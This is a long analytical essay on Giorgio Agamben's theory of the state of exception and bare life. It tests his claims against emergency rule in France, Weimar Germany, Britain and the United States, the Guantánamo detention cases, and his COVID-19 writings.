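# Giorgio Agamben on the state of exception, bare life and permanent emergency

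## What does Agamben mean by the state of exception and bare life?

Giorgio Agamben, born in 1942, is an Italian philosopher whose best-known work concerns what happens to people when a state suspends its own laws. He set out the theory in *Homo Sacer* (published in Italian in 1995) and extended it in *State of Exception* (2003). He argues that emergency rule, once temporary, has become a normal way of governing, and that it exposes people to power without the protection of law. The attacks of 11 September 2001 and the detentions that followed made *Homo Sacer* a standard reference in political theory.

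By "state of exception", Agamben means a condition in which a government suspends the legal order, in whole or part, in the name of preserving it. The term is wider than "state of emergency", a formally declared legal regime that gives a government extra powers, usually with conditions and a time limit. Bare life is life stripped of legal and political protection and so exposed to violence. Agamben does not mean biological life as such. A stateless detainee may be physically no different from a citizen, but people acting with the authority of a state have reduced him to bare life.

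### Schmitt, Foucault and Arendt

The idea of the exception comes from Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later joined the Nazi party. In *Political Theology* (1922), Schmitt defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception. He argued that laws are written for normal conditions and no rule applies to chaos, so somebody has to judge whether conditions are normal. Legislators cannot make that judgment in advance, because they cannot list what an emergency will look like or what it will take to end it. For Schmitt, whoever makes the final decision holds the highest power in the state, whatever the constitution provides about parliaments and courts. The sovereign is outside the legal order because he can suspend it, but also inside it because the order leaves that decision to him.

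In *Gigantomachy Concerning a Void*, an essay on martial law in the Philippines, Malabed (2025) points out that Schmitt's formula conflates an emergency with the decision to declare a state of exception. An invasion happens whether or not a ruler announces it, and the ruler decides only whether to declare a state of exception in response. In 1972, Ferdinand Marcos could decide to impose martial law on the Philippines, but not whether the country faced an emergency, unless the emergency was a fiction. Agamben often blurs this distinction.

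Agamben takes the idea of biopolitics, meaning politics concerned with managing the life and health of populations, from the French philosopher and historian Michel Foucault. Sovereigns once showed their power by putting people to death, often in public. On Foucault's account, modern states came to govern by managing birth rates, illness rates and life expectancy. Vatter (2013) explains in *Law and the Sacredness of Life* that Agamben found this account incomplete because Foucault could not say how a power devoted to keeping populations alive turned so quickly, in the totalitarian states, into a power that exterminated them.

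Hannah Arendt, the German-born political theorist, had approached the same catastrophe through the question of rights. In *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), she observed that when the stateless people of Europe between the wars lost their citizenship, they also lost the rights that declarations had promised to every human being. Those rights did little for people whose only claim to them was being human. In *The Human Condition* (1958), she argued that biological life and the labour that sustains it had moved to the centre of modern politics and crowded out political action. In the *Introduction for The Omnibus Homo Sacer*, the text that opens the 1995 book, Agamben finds it curious that Arendt never connected these two lines of work and that Foucault never dwelt on the concentration camp. He proposes to make the connection himself, using Schmitt's theory of sovereignty.

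### The argument of *Homo Sacer*

Agamben begins with the claim that the Greeks had no single word for life. *Zoē* meant the mere fact of living, which animals, humans and gods share, while *bios* meant the way of life proper to an individual or group, such as a philosopher's or a citizen's. Aristotle says in the *Politics* that the city comes into being for the sake of living but exists for the sake of living well. In this scheme, food, shelter and reproduction belong to the household, and politics concerns what lies beyond them.

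Agamben reads this division as an exclusion that is also an inclusion. Aristotle keeps mere living out of the city but defines the city by contrast with it, so mere living stays in the definition of politics as the thing left out. Agamben thinks the legal exception has the same structure. He writes, "The rule applies to the exception in no longer applying, in withdrawing from it," a sentence that Vatter singles out as the axiom of the whole theory.

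Agamben argues that law can keep its hold on people by abandoning them, a relation he calls the ban. He takes it to be the original political relation, older than any contract or shared identity. The outlaw is an example. Unlike a man living in another country, who is beyond a court's reach, an outlaw has been named by the court and left to anyone who wants to attack him. Swiffen (2012), in *Derrida Contra Agamben*, goes through the medieval cases that Agamben uses. In old Germanic law, a wrongdoer cast out by the community was *friedlos*, "without peace". Others could kill him without penalty and were forbidden to shelter him. English law described the bandit as having a "wolf's head", halfway between man and animal.

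The book takes its title from the Roman version of this figure, the *homo sacer*, or sacred man. According to the lexicographer Festus, he is someone whom the people have judged for a crime. Religious law forbids sacrificing him, but whoever kills him is not condemned for homicide, so he is excluded from both the human and the divine order. Finlayson (2010), in *“Bare Life” and Politics in Agamben's Reading of Aristotle*, relays a puzzle that the philosopher Paul Patton raised: the sacred man is supposed to be outside the law, yet he owes his peculiar status entirely to Roman law. Agamben could accept this, because the ban is itself a legal way of being outside the law.

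Agamben's next claim, that the production of bare life is the original activity of sovereign power, is harder to defend because the Roman evidence does not obviously support it. *The Discreet Charm of the “Anarchist Sublime”* goes back to the early sources and finds that the penalty was aimed at the powerful. The Twelve Tables, Rome's law code of 451–450 BCE, imposed it on a patron who defrauded his client, a dependant with little legal standing of his own. A law of 449 BCE imposed it on anyone who violated the tribunes of the plebs, the officials who protected commoners. Agamben concedes in passing that such laws could found a power to counterbalance the sovereign, and then moves on to the emperors. The structure he describes still holds, since a patrician whom the law had declared *sacer* could be killed as freely as anyone else under the same penalty. But if commoners could use the sanction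 against people more powerful than themselves, it is difficult to see it as the sovereign's founding act.

Agamben holds that bare life was at the margin of politics in the ancient world and that modern states have brought it to the centre. Democracies have done this as much as dictatorships, because they promise freedom and happiness to the same living body that sovereign power can leave unprotected. Every citizen is therefore potentially a *homo sacer*. This potential becomes fact in the camp, by which Agamben means any space where a government makes the exception lasting and treats those inside as bare life. In Raulff's *An Interview with Giorgio Agamben* (2004), he stresses that the Nazi regime prepared for the camps by legal steps, first stripping Jews of every remaining right of citizenship and only then erasing them as legal subjects altogether. The legal basis for internment was *Schutzhaft*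 ("protective custody"), which was a kind of state of exception and not part of ordinary criminal law.

Agamben therefore concludes, in the most quoted and most disputed line of *Homo Sacer*, that the camp and not the city is today "the fundamental biopolitical paradigm of the West". Andrew Norris's critical essay on the book, *The exemplary exception* (2003), lists the other figures Agamben discusses alongside the camp prisoner: refugees, subjects of medical experiments and patients in irreversible coma. The central example remains the *Muselmann*, camp slang for a prisoner so starved and broken that he no longer responded to anything around him. Agamben sees in the camps what politics has been all along, and Norris shows how far this is from Arendt, who saw them as the destruction of politics.

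### What *State of Exception* adds

In the second book, Agamben looks more closely at the suspension of law. Jurists had long disagreed about whether emergency power belongs inside the legal order, because constitutions provide for it, or outside, as a political fact that no text can regulate. Agamben thinks both sides assume a boundary that the state of exception erases. Officials who act under it neither apply the law nor simply break it. He describes this zone to Raulff as a void that is constitutive of the legal system, meaning that law could not be what it is without the possibility of being suspended.

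One result is what he calls force-of-law, a phrase he borrows from the French philosopher Jacques Derrida and prints with the word "law" crossed out. A state of exception separates statutes from the binding force they normally have. A statute stays on the books while officials decline to apply it, and decrees and orders that no legislature has passed bind people as statutes would. As Swiffen puts it, any sovereign act may then carry legal force, whether or not it is legally valid.

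Agamben finds his historical model in another Roman institution, the *iustitium*, literally a standstill of law. When news of a grave threat reached Rome, the Senate could call on the consuls, and in extreme cases on every citizen, to do whatever the safety of the state required. The courts closed. Most writers on emergency powers start instead from the Roman dictatorship, in which a magistrate received extraordinary authority for a limited term. The difference matters to Agamben because a dictator held a legal office with a legal mandate, whereas the *iustitium* created no office and conferred no new powers, but only removed restraints. A citizen who killed during it was neither executing the law nor clearly violating it, and the status of his act would depend on what people decided afterwards. If the *iustitium* is the right model, then modern emergency rule is fundamentally an absence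 of law, and people who try to control it with mandates and time limits misunderstand its nature, though this is a large conclusion to draw from the choice of one precedent over another.

The last part of the argument concerns a quarrel between Schmitt and Walter Benjamin, the German-Jewish critic who died fleeing the Nazis in 1940. Agamben calls it a battle of giants over a void. In "Critique of Violence" (1921), Benjamin distinguished violence that founds law and violence that preserves it from a "divine" violence that does neither and breaks the cycle. Agamben reads Schmitt's theory of sovereignty as a reply. By making the suspension of law the sovereign's own decision, Schmitt keeps even lawless violence tied to the legal order. In Malabed's account, the two disagree about who owns the exception. Schmitt gives the sovereign a monopoly over it, while Benjamin places it outside the law,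 where a sovereign can at most try to shut it out. The evidence that Schmitt had Benjamin in mind is circumstantial (Schmitt read and wrote for the journal that published the essay), but the philosophical disagreement does not depend on it.

In his last reply to Schmitt, in 1940, Benjamin wrote that the state of emergency in which people lived had become the rule. If so, Schmitt's device no longer works, because a sovereign cannot suspend the law to restore normality when there is no normality to restore. Benjamin concluded that the task was to bring about a "real" state of exception, and Agamben sides with him. Prozorov (2014), in *Agamben and Politics*, a sympathetic introduction, explains the phrase as a condition in which human practice has cut all its ties to law, so that no legal order remains that could abandon anyone.

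### Three claims

Agamben makes at least three claims that need different evidence, so it is a mistake to accept or reject them all together, as his readers often do.

The conceptual claim is that the exception reveals that law, by its nature, can reach living people by withdrawing from them. Only analysis and argument can settle this claim. The historical claim is that emergency has become a normal technique of government. Agamben (2004), in *State of Exception*, dates the change to the twentieth century, according to the publisher's summary, and the record of emergency statutes and decrees from the First World War to Guantánamo can support or contradict him. The predictive claim is that this way of governing can turn democracies into totalitarian states.

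Agamben is least precise about the last of these. The summary of *State of Exception* refers to a "potential" for transformation, which may never be realized. In *Homo Sacer* he asserts an inner solidarity between democracy and totalitarianism, but warns that he does not mean this as a claim about historical events, since the differences between the two are enormous. Yet he also writes there of modern democracy's gradual convergence with totalitarian states, which is a claim about historical events.

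The claims are also fairly independent. A constitutional lawyer could agree that emergency powers have become routine but see no connection to Aristotle. Someone else might find the analysis of the ban illuminating and still expect most democracies to survive their emergencies intact.

### Objections to the concepts

In the seminar published as *The Beast and the Sovereign*, Derrida questioned Agamben's claim that Aristotle kept *zoē* out of politics, since Aristotle's famous definition calls man a *politikon zōon*, a political living being, and he keeps adding that man is so by nature. Agamben had anticipated this objection in *Homo Sacer*, where he argues that "political" is not an attribute of the living being as such but a specific difference, the feature that marks humans off within the class of living things. In Swiffen's account, Derrida replies that the two descriptions amount to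 the same thing, because man's way of being alive is to be political. Agamben's answer has a further weakness. In his next sentence, he notes that Aristotle distinguishes human politics from that of other living beings by its link to language, but if other animals have politics too, being political cannot be what sets humans apart.

The wider evidence is worse for Agamben. Finlayson, after a close reading of the *Politics*, concludes that Aristotle does not draw the distinction Agamben describes between *zoē* and *bios*. Aristotle writes of the *bios* of grazing cattle and sorts animals by their *bioi*. The literary scholar Laurent Dubreuil, whom Swiffen cites, found a passage in Plato's *Timaeus* that reverses the terms, using *bios* for life in general and *zoē* for a single lifetime. *The (Bio)Political Animal*, a recent conference paper in classics, lists seven critical studies published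 between 2006 and 2022 and judges their criticisms valid.

The best reply is to drop the argument from vocabulary. Aristotle does contrast living with living well, and he does assign the first largely to the household, whichever nouns he uses. We also don't need Greek to see that a state can strip a person of protection and leave him open to violence. Swiffen argues roughly this, saying that Agamben's account of origins is forced but his account of sovereignty may be worth having anyway. That seems right, but without the Greek distinction Agamben loses his main warrant for saying that one structure has governed Western politics for twenty-four centuries. Bare life becomes something that particular governments impose at particular times.

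Norris raises a different objection, about what an extreme example can prove. He asks why Agamben chooses the Nazi camps rather than Stalin's, and why a prisoner on death row in Texas should illustrate the metaphysics of the West rather than a defect in Texan institutions. Norris thinks Agamben's own premises leave him unable to answer. *Homo Sacer* defines an exception as something included by being left out, and an example, its mirror image, as something set apart by being included. But Agamben also accepts from Schmitt that no rule governs the decision on the exception. Norris argues that no rule can then govern the choice of an example either, so Agamben can only decree that the camp is exemplary, which would itself be a sovereign decision of the kind he criticizes.

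Agamben's defence is that he is not a historian and works with paradigms, as Foucault did with the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every cell. Foucault used it to make sense of schools and hospitals. In the lecture *What is a Paradigm?*, Agamben (2002) explains the method with the example of a Latin grammar. The teacher declines *rosa*, "rose", and the pupil learns how to handle a whole class of nouns. The reasoning goes from one particular to another, without a general law above them. Agamben also repeats that example and exception mirror each other, which concedes Norris's premise. But the grammar example shows where Norris goes too far. A teacher picks *rosa* more or less at whim, but the pupil doesn't have to accept the result on authority, because he can check whether other nouns decline the same way. The camp can be checked in a similar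 way, by asking of a given detention centre who has suspended which protections, for how long, and with what remedy. The defence does not justify the word "fundamental", however, since a paradigm may not apply beyond its own class of cases, just as *rosa* doesn't show the pupil how Latin verbs work.

Norris also defends Agamben against the likely liberal objection that the absence of law was to blame for the camps. He cites John Locke, who held that nobody can consent to slavery but still allowed it for captives who had forfeited their lives by aggression. Locke reasoned that such a captive is as good as dead already, and that his master does him no injury. The captive is therefore an example of bare life within a theory of natural rights.

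*Agamben, Hegel, and the State of Exception* raises the third objection, that Agamben treats the exception as the hidden ground of modern liberal democracies, a condition of their possibility that persists whatever they do. *Homo Sacer* does call the state of exception the "hidden foundation" of the political system. But if the exception underlies every state, it tells us little about the difference between a good state and a bad one. And if all legal and normative standards lapse within the exception, there are none left for choosing what should come next. Totalitarianism and democracy are then equally possible outcomes, and Agamben's preference for Benjamin over Schmitt looks arbitrary.

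The legal scholar Oren Gross, whom Vatter quotes at length, makes a related point. He argues that an exception makes sense only against an ordinary case. If the sovereign can freely decide what is normal, the exception replaces the rule and the word "exception" loses its meaning. Agamben would probably reply that this accurately describes the present. That answer is clever, but it turns a conceptual claim into a historical one, which depends on historical evidence.

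Prozorov offers the better defence against the charge that Agamben treats the exception as a permanent ground. He thinks English-speaking critics have read Agamben's diagnosis but ignored his remedy. Agamben wants to make the machinery of law and sovereignty "inoperative", to switch it off and free what it controlled for other uses, and this aim would make little sense if he thought the exception inescapable. The defence does not supply the missing standard, however, because it shows where Agamben wants to go but not why someone in the legal void should prefer his direction to Schmitt's. Agamben could answer that arrangements are better the fewer people they leave for others to kill with impunity. But he never quite states this moral premise, and anyone who adopted it would have to rank emergency regimes against one another, which he seldom does.

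## Did emergency rule become normal, from the First World War to Guantánamo?

Agamben's historical evidence is a survey of emergency law in Europe and the United States, in the first chapter of *State of Exception*. He begins with the French Revolution, when the assembly created the state of siege, which transferred policing powers from civilian authorities to the military. But he puts the turning point in the First World War, when European governments got used to making law by decree.

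### Government by decree in France and Germany

On 2 August 1914, President Poincaré put the whole of France under a state of siege, and parliament turned his decree into law two days later. The state of siege lasted until 12 October 1919, eleven months after the armistice. Parliament did not sit for the first six months of the war. Agamben writes that many of the laws it passed after it returned simply handed its powers to the government. A law of February 1918, for instance, let ministers regulate the production and trade of food almost entirely by decree.

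Government by decree continued after the war, with economic trouble as the new justification. In 1924 Poincaré's government obtained full powers over finance for four months to defend the franc. In 1935 Pierre Laval's government issued more than 500 decrees "having force of law" to avoid a devaluation. The left, led by Léon Blum, attacked this as a fascist practice. After taking office, it asked for full powers in June 1937 to devalue the franc. Parliament refused Blum but granted the powers to his successor by the end of the month. Agamben concludes that every political side had by then accepted government by decree.

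Agamben's French examples are good evidence that the executive took over much of lawmaking, but a decree on the exchange rate doesn't expose anyone to violence. He uses "state of exception" both for governments that legislate without parliament and for governments that strip people of legal protection, and the French examples are mostly about the former. They also show that parliament could still set a time limit in 1924 and turn down a prime minister in 1937.

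In Germany, Article 48 of the Weimar Constitution let the president use the armed forces to restore order and suspend seven articles on fundamental rights. The Reichstag never passed the law that was supposed to limit this power. By Agamben's count, governments used the article on more than 250 occasions, in both political and economic crises. They used it to imprison thousands of communists, to set up special courts that could pass death sentences, and to deal with the collapse of the mark in 1923. When Chancellor Brüning lost his majority in July 1930, President Hindenburg let him stay in office and govern by decree. The Reichstag met only seven times from then until Hitler came to power.

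Hitler's government continued the method. Its decree of 28 February 1933 suspended the constitution's protections of personal liberty, and nobody ever revoked it. In a lecture based on the same chapter, Agamben therefore describes the entire Third Reich as a state of exception that lasted twelve years.

### Does emergency rule lead to dictatorship?

Agamben concludes from Weimar that constitutional dictatorship, meaning emergency power that a constitution grants for its own protection, is a phase that "leads inevitably to the establishment of a totalitarian regime". Shortly before, he makes the more careful claim that Hitler could probably not have taken power if Germany had not already spent nearly three years under presidential rule without a working parliament. That would make emergency rule a necessary condition of the Nazi dictatorship, whereas "inevitably" makes it a sufficient one.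 The German case can support the more careful claim, but the claim of inevitability would need many more cases, and several in the same chapter contradict it.

On 3 August 1914, the Swiss parliament gave the government "unlimited power" to protect the country's security, integrity and neutrality. Agamben says these powers were even broader and vaguer than those of governments at war. He shows that jurists in a democracy worked as hard as any authoritarian to justify unlimited power. But Switzerland did not become totalitarian, and neither did France after its five-year state of siege. Agamben himself notes a relative pause in the use of Article 48 between 1925 and 1929, so even the Weimar Republic recovered from the emergency of 1923.

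Something similar happened in France in 1961, when Charles de Gaulle invoked Article 16 of the present constitution during the Algerian crisis. The article lets the president take all necessary measures when a grave threat has interrupted the regular functioning of public institutions. Agamben points out that their functioning had not been interrupted, so de Gaulle was stretching the article. But de Gaulle gave up the powers that September, and no president had used them again when Agamben wrote.

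France in 1940 is the best additional case for Agamben. He writes that by the time Marshal Pétain took power, parliament had little power left after years of handing over its functions. That may have made Pétain's rise easier, though the German invasion contributed much more to it.

Emergency rule therefore does not lead inevitably to dictatorship. It remains plausible that long emergencies weaken the institutions that could resist a dictator. If so, mandates, time limits and working parliaments are obvious candidates for what distinguished Switzerland from Germany. Agamben has little interest in these because he prefers the *iustitium* to the Roman dictatorship as his model. But Bull (2004), in *States don’t really mind their citizens dying*, a review of the book, notes that according to Livy, Roman dictators routinely proclaimed the *iustitium*. The two institutions were therefore not alternatives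 in the way Agamben's argument requires.

### How normal is normal?

Agamben argues that France did not use Article 16 again because declared emergencies have gradually given way to "security" as the ordinary technique of government. This may well be true, but it makes the historical claim hard to test, because either declaring an emergency or not declaring one would confirm it. Bull agrees that declarations may become rarer as governments absorb emergency powers into ordinary law. But he asks when such powers stop being exceptional and become the norm, which some later exception could suspend, and Agamben does not answer this question.

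*Legalizing Lawlessness* (Humphreys, 2006), a review essay for international lawyers, supplies figures on emergencies that Agamben's book lacks. By 1996 at least 147 countries had constitutional provisions for emergencies. An estimated 30 countries were under some form of emergency in 1978, and 70 in 1986. These two estimates come from different authors, who may not have counted the same things, but they do suggest that emergencies were common. The executive can declare an emergency by itself in only 50 of the 147 constitutions, which suggests that Schmitt's sovereign, who decides alone, is in a minority, at least on paper. Another 49 explicitly require parliament to confirm the decision, and 16 leave it to the legislature alone.

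Emergency rule can be common without being permanent. Bull complains that Agamben hardly acknowledges one of the main uses of modern emergencies, dealing with strikes. Britain passed its first Emergency Powers Act in 1920 and used it against the miners the following year. The emergency over the General Strike of 1926 lasted eight months, and Edward Heath's government declared five emergencies in the 1970s, all over strikes. All of these emergencies were temporary responses to particular disputes.

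The United States is better evidence of permanence. President George W. Bush declared a national emergency three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and he and his successors have renewed it every year. Several dozen others are also in force, the oldest declared over Iran in 1979. Congress tried to prevent this with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, under which an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, but renewal became a formality. This fits well with Agamben's description of a provisional measure becoming normal. Most of these emergencies, however, serve as the legal basis for economic sanctions. A person under sanctions may suffer serious harm, such as losing access to his bank account, without becoming a *homo sacer*.

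Some of the powers created in 2001 did expire. Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, the main security statute passed after the September 11 attacks, let investigators demand business records, and the National Security Agency used it to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk. Section 215 lapsed in March 2020 when Congress did not renew it.

### The order of 13 November 2001

For his contemporary example, Agamben contrasts the PATRIOT Act with a later presidential order. The Act, which became law on 26 October 2001, let the attorney general detain foreigners suspected of endangering national security, but the government had to begin deporting them or charge them with a crime within seven days. On 13 November, Bush issued a military order that allowed the armed forces to hold non-citizens suspected of terrorism with no time limit. The order did not require a trial, and any trial would be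 before a military commission.

Agamben's summary makes the Act look milder than it was. Section 412 also allowed the attorney general to keep holding a person whom no country would take, for renewable periods of six months. But the detainee could petition a federal court for habeas corpus, which requires the jailer to justify the detention to a judge. Bush's order was meant to remove that option. Brännström (2008), in *How I learned to stop worrying and use the legal argument*, quotes the clause that barred detainees from seeking a remedy in any American court, any foreign court or any international tribunal.

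Agamben thought the order was new because it "radically erases any legal status of the individual". The government treated the Taliban fighters it captured in Afghanistan neither as prisoners of war, who have rights under the Geneva Conventions, nor as accused people, who can expect a trial. They were only "detainees", and Agamben calls their detention indefinite in its nature as well as its length, because no law or judge controlled it. He therefore considers the prisoners at Guantánamo Bay, the American naval base in Cuba where the military began holding such men in January 2002, the clearest present case of bare life. He told Raulff that their legal situation was comparable to that of prisoners in the Nazi camps.

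The government hardly used section 412, the power that had limits; officials could usually hold foreigners under ordinary immigration law. Its first known use came only in 2019, against Adham Hassoun, a stateless Palestinian who had finished a prison sentence for supporting terrorism. A federal judge ordered his release in 2020, and the government deported him weeks later. So Agamben was right to treat the November order as the more important measure. It is harder to say whether the order succeeded in putting people beyond the law.

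### What the courts changed

In June 2004 the Supreme Court ruled against the government in two cases on the same day. In *Rasul v. Bush*, it held that federal courts could hear habeas petitions from Guantánamo, because the United States had complete jurisdiction and control over the base even though Cuba kept formal sovereignty. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld*, it held that an American citizen detained as an enemy combatant must have a meaningful chance to contest the detention before an impartial judge.

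In Brännström's account, the Pentagon responded nine days after the rulings by setting up tribunals to review whether each detainee was an enemy combatant. These tribunals were not bound by a court's rules of evidence. At the end of 2005, Congress passed the Detainee Treatment Act, which took habeas corpus away from Guantánamo detainees, and the government asked the courts to dismiss some 160 pending cases. In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), the Supreme Court refused to apply the Act to pending cases and held that the military commissions violated both American military law and the Geneva Conventions. Congress then passed the Military Commissions Act, which gave defendants better procedures but also barred pending habeas cases. In *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008), the Court struck down that bar by five votes to four and held that the detainees had a constitutional right to habeas corpus.

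Agamben wrote that the detention was "entirely removed from the law and from judicial oversight". That was a fair account of what the government wanted in 2003, but it was no longer true of Guantánamo after *Boumediene*. The comparison with the Nazi camps also fails on judicial oversight, because no Jewish prisoner could take the camp authorities to court and win.

The right to a hearing did not guarantee release, though. Moath al-Alwi, whom the military had held at the base since 2002 for fighting with the Taliban, argued that the government's authority to detain him had run out. In *Al-Alwi v. Trump* (2018), a federal appeals court upheld his detention. He left in January 2025, when the Biden administration decided to send him and ten other men to Oman (Stewart, *US dramatically shrinks Guantanamo prisoner population to 15 men*, Reuters).

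The prison at Guantánamo held roughly 680 men at its peak in 2003. Of about 780 who passed through it, 15 were still there in July 2026, according to *Guantánamo’s “legal black hole” remains US headache*, a Justice Info report. Six of the 15 had never been charged, two had been convicted, and the rest were in pre-trial litigation. One of the six is Abu Zubaydah, whom American agents took into custody in 2002 and tortured in secret CIA prisons. The United States later conceded that he was not a member of al-Qaeda. His lawyer says Abu Zubaydah has asked many times to be charged, even in a military commission, and that the government has denied or ignored every request.

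Arendt's test for whether someone has been forced outside the law was whether he would be better off if he committed a crime. Abu Zubaydah evidently thinks he would be better off accused of one. Agamben's description is still largely right for the six uncharged men, more than two decades later and despite *Boumediene*. But most of the 780 detainees have left, so the camp looks more like a wrong done to particular people, which officials have been slow to end, than a model for governing everyone.

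### Too little law or too much?

Johns (2005), in *Guantánamo Bay and the Annihilation of the Exception*, argues that, contrary to Agamben's account, Guantánamo has an excess of law and is "a work of legal representation and classification". The Pentagon's procedures support this reading. By the summer of 2004 it had military commissions to try detainees, yearly reviews of whether to keep holding them, and new tribunals to decide whether they were enemy combatants. In Johns's view, these procedures helped officials avoid the experience of deciding on an exception. Johns therefore argues for recovering a sense of decision within the law and thinks that insisting on more rules would miss the problem.

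The geographer Derek Gregory accepts the description but asks what purpose all that law served. In *The Black Flag*, he shows government lawyers using the base's odd status in two opposite ways. For habeas corpus, they argued that Guantánamo was outside the United States, so detainees could not turn to American courts. The federal crime of torture covered only acts committed outside the United States, but the statute counted all areas under American jurisdiction as inside, so the lawyers could treat the base as inside too. The aim was to leave prisoners unable to challenge their detention and interrogators safe from prosecution. Gregory quotes another scholar, Christiane Wilke, who calls Guantánamo "a place of rightlessness" in a context that was not lawless.

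That reply seems right, and the USS Cole case illustrates it well. Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri, accused of planning the bombing that killed 17 American sailors in 2000, has had defence lawyers, years of hearings and a 2023 ruling that threw out evidence obtained by torture. Yet Rosenberg (2026) reports in *Guantanamo Dispatch* that the military could go on holding him indefinitely even if a jury acquitted him. Davitti (2019) similarly argues that the abandonment of refugees is inherent in the refugee policies the European Union adopted.

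Johns's objection counts heavily against Agamben's idea of a legal void, because officials filled Guantánamo with legal rules. But it fits his idea of the ban, since those rules kept the detainees in American hands without protecting them. And if lawyers built this arrangement, other lawyers can try to dismantle it. Brännström makes this point against Agamben, who thinks the real task is to leave law behind. She argues that claiming legal rights for the detainees was among the best ways to oppose their treatment, because it asserted that they were legal subjects at all. *Boumediene*, decided two months after her article appeared, supports her argument.

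The base now also holds people whom the November order never covered. A migrant centre there originally dealt with people intercepted at sea, and under a 2025 executive order the government began expanding it for people transferred from the United States. The Center for Victims of Torture's overview, *Guantánamo Bay Detention Facility*, stresses that these migrants are legally distinct from the terrorism suspects. In September 2026 the government deported eight Somali men after holding them at the base for about a month. One of them, Adam Abdullah, had no criminal record and was working legally in Minnesota while he awaited an asylum decision, according to MPR News' *Man arrested in St. Paul among 8 deported to Somalia from Guantanamo* (2026). His case shows that the government can use the same remote site for people it accuses of no violence, although being held there is not enough reason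 to call him another *homo sacer*.

### What the book offers lawyers

Humphreys recommends *State of Exception* to lawyers while conceding that its evidence is thin. He values Agamben's search for the older legal ideas behind modern claims of emergency, and his challenge to the comfortable view that more law always means more rule of law. Human rights treaties illustrate the problem because they allow a state to suspend certain rights, a step called derogation, during an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. A government can then lawfully infringe basic rights, and somebody has to decide who loses protection.

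Humphreys's main complaint is that Agamben barely discusses the separation of powers and ignores the courts altogether. Against this, he cites a 2004 British case in which the government had derogated from its human rights obligations to detain eight foreigners without trial. The Law Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted the government's judgment that an emergency existed, but rejected the detentions because they were disproportionate and discriminated against foreigners when citizens could be terrorists too. The case is awkward for Schmitt's theory, and for Agamben's use of it, because the government could decide that there was an emergency without having final authority over how to respond to it.

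Humphreys does not think the courts settled the matter. Writing in 2006, he observed that the detainees' victory in *Rasul* had led Congress to remove their access to habeas corpus, so a successful challenge enlarged the zone without rights. *Boumediene* later reversed that result. In Britain, the government replaced detention with house arrest and electronic tagging, which reminded Humphreys of the biopolitical control described in *Homo Sacer*. The resemblance is real, but a man at home with an electronic tag is much better off than Abu Zubaydah, and a theory of emergency power should be able to explain why.

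## Were Agamben's COVID-19 essays right?

Italy's cabinet declared a state of emergency on 31 January 2020, after two Chinese tourists in Rome tested positive for the new coronavirus. On 23 February, during an outbreak south-east of Milan, it sealed off eleven northern towns. Agamben attacked these measures three days later in an article that appeared in English both as *The state of exception provoked by an unmotivated emergency* (2020) and as "The Invention of an Epidemic". He kept publishing short pieces about the pandemic for more than a year, and they appalled many readers who had admired *Homo Sacer*.

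### From "a normal flu" to the vaccination pass

Agamben's first article relied on a statement by Italy's National Research Council, which Mitropoulos, in *The pandemic, and the pandemonium of European philosophy* (2020), dates to 22 February. The council said there was no epidemic in Italy. It estimated that 80–90% of cases caused light or moderate symptoms, that 10–15% might develop pneumonia, usually with a good outcome, and that 4% of patients needed intensive care. Agamben concluded that the disease was a normal flu and asked why the authorities were spreading panic.

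His first answer was that governments increasingly used the state of exception as a normal way of governing, and with terrorism exhausted as a justification, "the invention of an epidemic could offer the ideal pretext" for going further. His second was that citizens had lived in fear for so long that they had come to need collective panic, so they gave up freedom for a safety that governments had taught them to want. He also noted that the decree applied to any municipality with a single case of unknown origin, and predicted that such vague wording would soon let the government extend the restrictions to every region, which it did within two weeks.

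By 17 March all of Italy was in lockdown. In *Clarifications*, Agamben set aside the gravity of the disease and wrote that Italians were willing to give up work, friendships, religious and political beliefs, and even funerals to avoid it. He concluded that "our society no longer believes in anything but bare life". He worried most about what would come after. Wars had left barbed wire and nuclear power plants, and he thought the epidemic would probably leave closed universities, online lectures and a population that no longer met to discuss politics.

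In *A Question*, published in April 2020, Agamben asked how the restrictions could legally continue once the emergency decrees expired, and why jurists were silent about it. He also rejected the moral case for lockdown, arguing that a rule requiring us to renounce the good in order to save the good contradicts itself. This argument is weak because people often give up some of a good now to have more of it later without contradicting themselves, as when a patient stays in bed for a month in order to walk again.

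Agamben made his firmest predictions in May. *Biosecurity and politics* draws on a 2013 book by Patrick Zylberman, who had described how health security was becoming central to political strategy. Officials would plan around worst-case scenarios, and the citizen's right to health would become a legal duty to be healthy. Agamben thought this had happened. He wrote that university lectures would be permanently online from the following year and that gatherings for politics or friendship would remain forbidden. Twelve days later, in *Requiem for the Students*, he wrote that student life, after almost ten centuries, "now ends forever". He also wrote that professors who agreed to teach only online were the perfect equivalent of those who swore allegiance to the Fascist regime in 1931.

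The last group of texts concerns the "green pass", a certificate of vaccination, recovery or a recent negative test that Italy began requiring for indoor restaurants, museums and gyms in August 2021. In "Second-class citizens", which the literary scholar Eve (2021) quotes at length, Agamben compared the treatment of people without a pass to that of Jews under fascism and wrote that they would bear "a virtual yellow star". He and Massimo Cacciari, a philosopher and former mayor of Venice, then protested against the pass together, arguing that it threatened its holders even more than the unvaccinated because it could be used to monitor all their movements (Cacciari and Agamben, 2021).

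At the end of July, in the second of the *Two Texts on the Green Pass* (2021), Agamben wrote that critics had unjustly accused him of comparing the pass with the persecution of the Jews. He said that only a fool could equate the two, and that he had drawn a "purely juridical analogy" between two sets of rules that governments had adopted by decree and that discriminated against a category of people. But he had written about the yellow star earlier that month, and that reference was not about legislative procedure. The juridical analogy is also poor, because an Italian could get a pass by taking a test, whereas Jews could do nothing to escape the category in which the racial laws of 1938 placed them.

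### Nancy, Esposito and Žižek

The French philosopher Jean-Luc Nancy, an old friend of Agamben's, answered the first article within a day. He objected to the comparison with flu because the new virus had no vaccine and seemed about thirty times as deadly to those it infected. He also recalled that when doctors told him almost thirty years earlier that he needed a heart transplant, Agamben was one of the few friends who advised him not to listen. Nancy thought he would have died if he had followed that advice. *The Epidemic, the Sovereign, and the Age of (Mis)Information* explains that Nancy also questioned Agamben's picture of free individuals facing a system of control. In his view, people are bound to one another from the start, and science and medicine were the least bad way to stop the epidemic.

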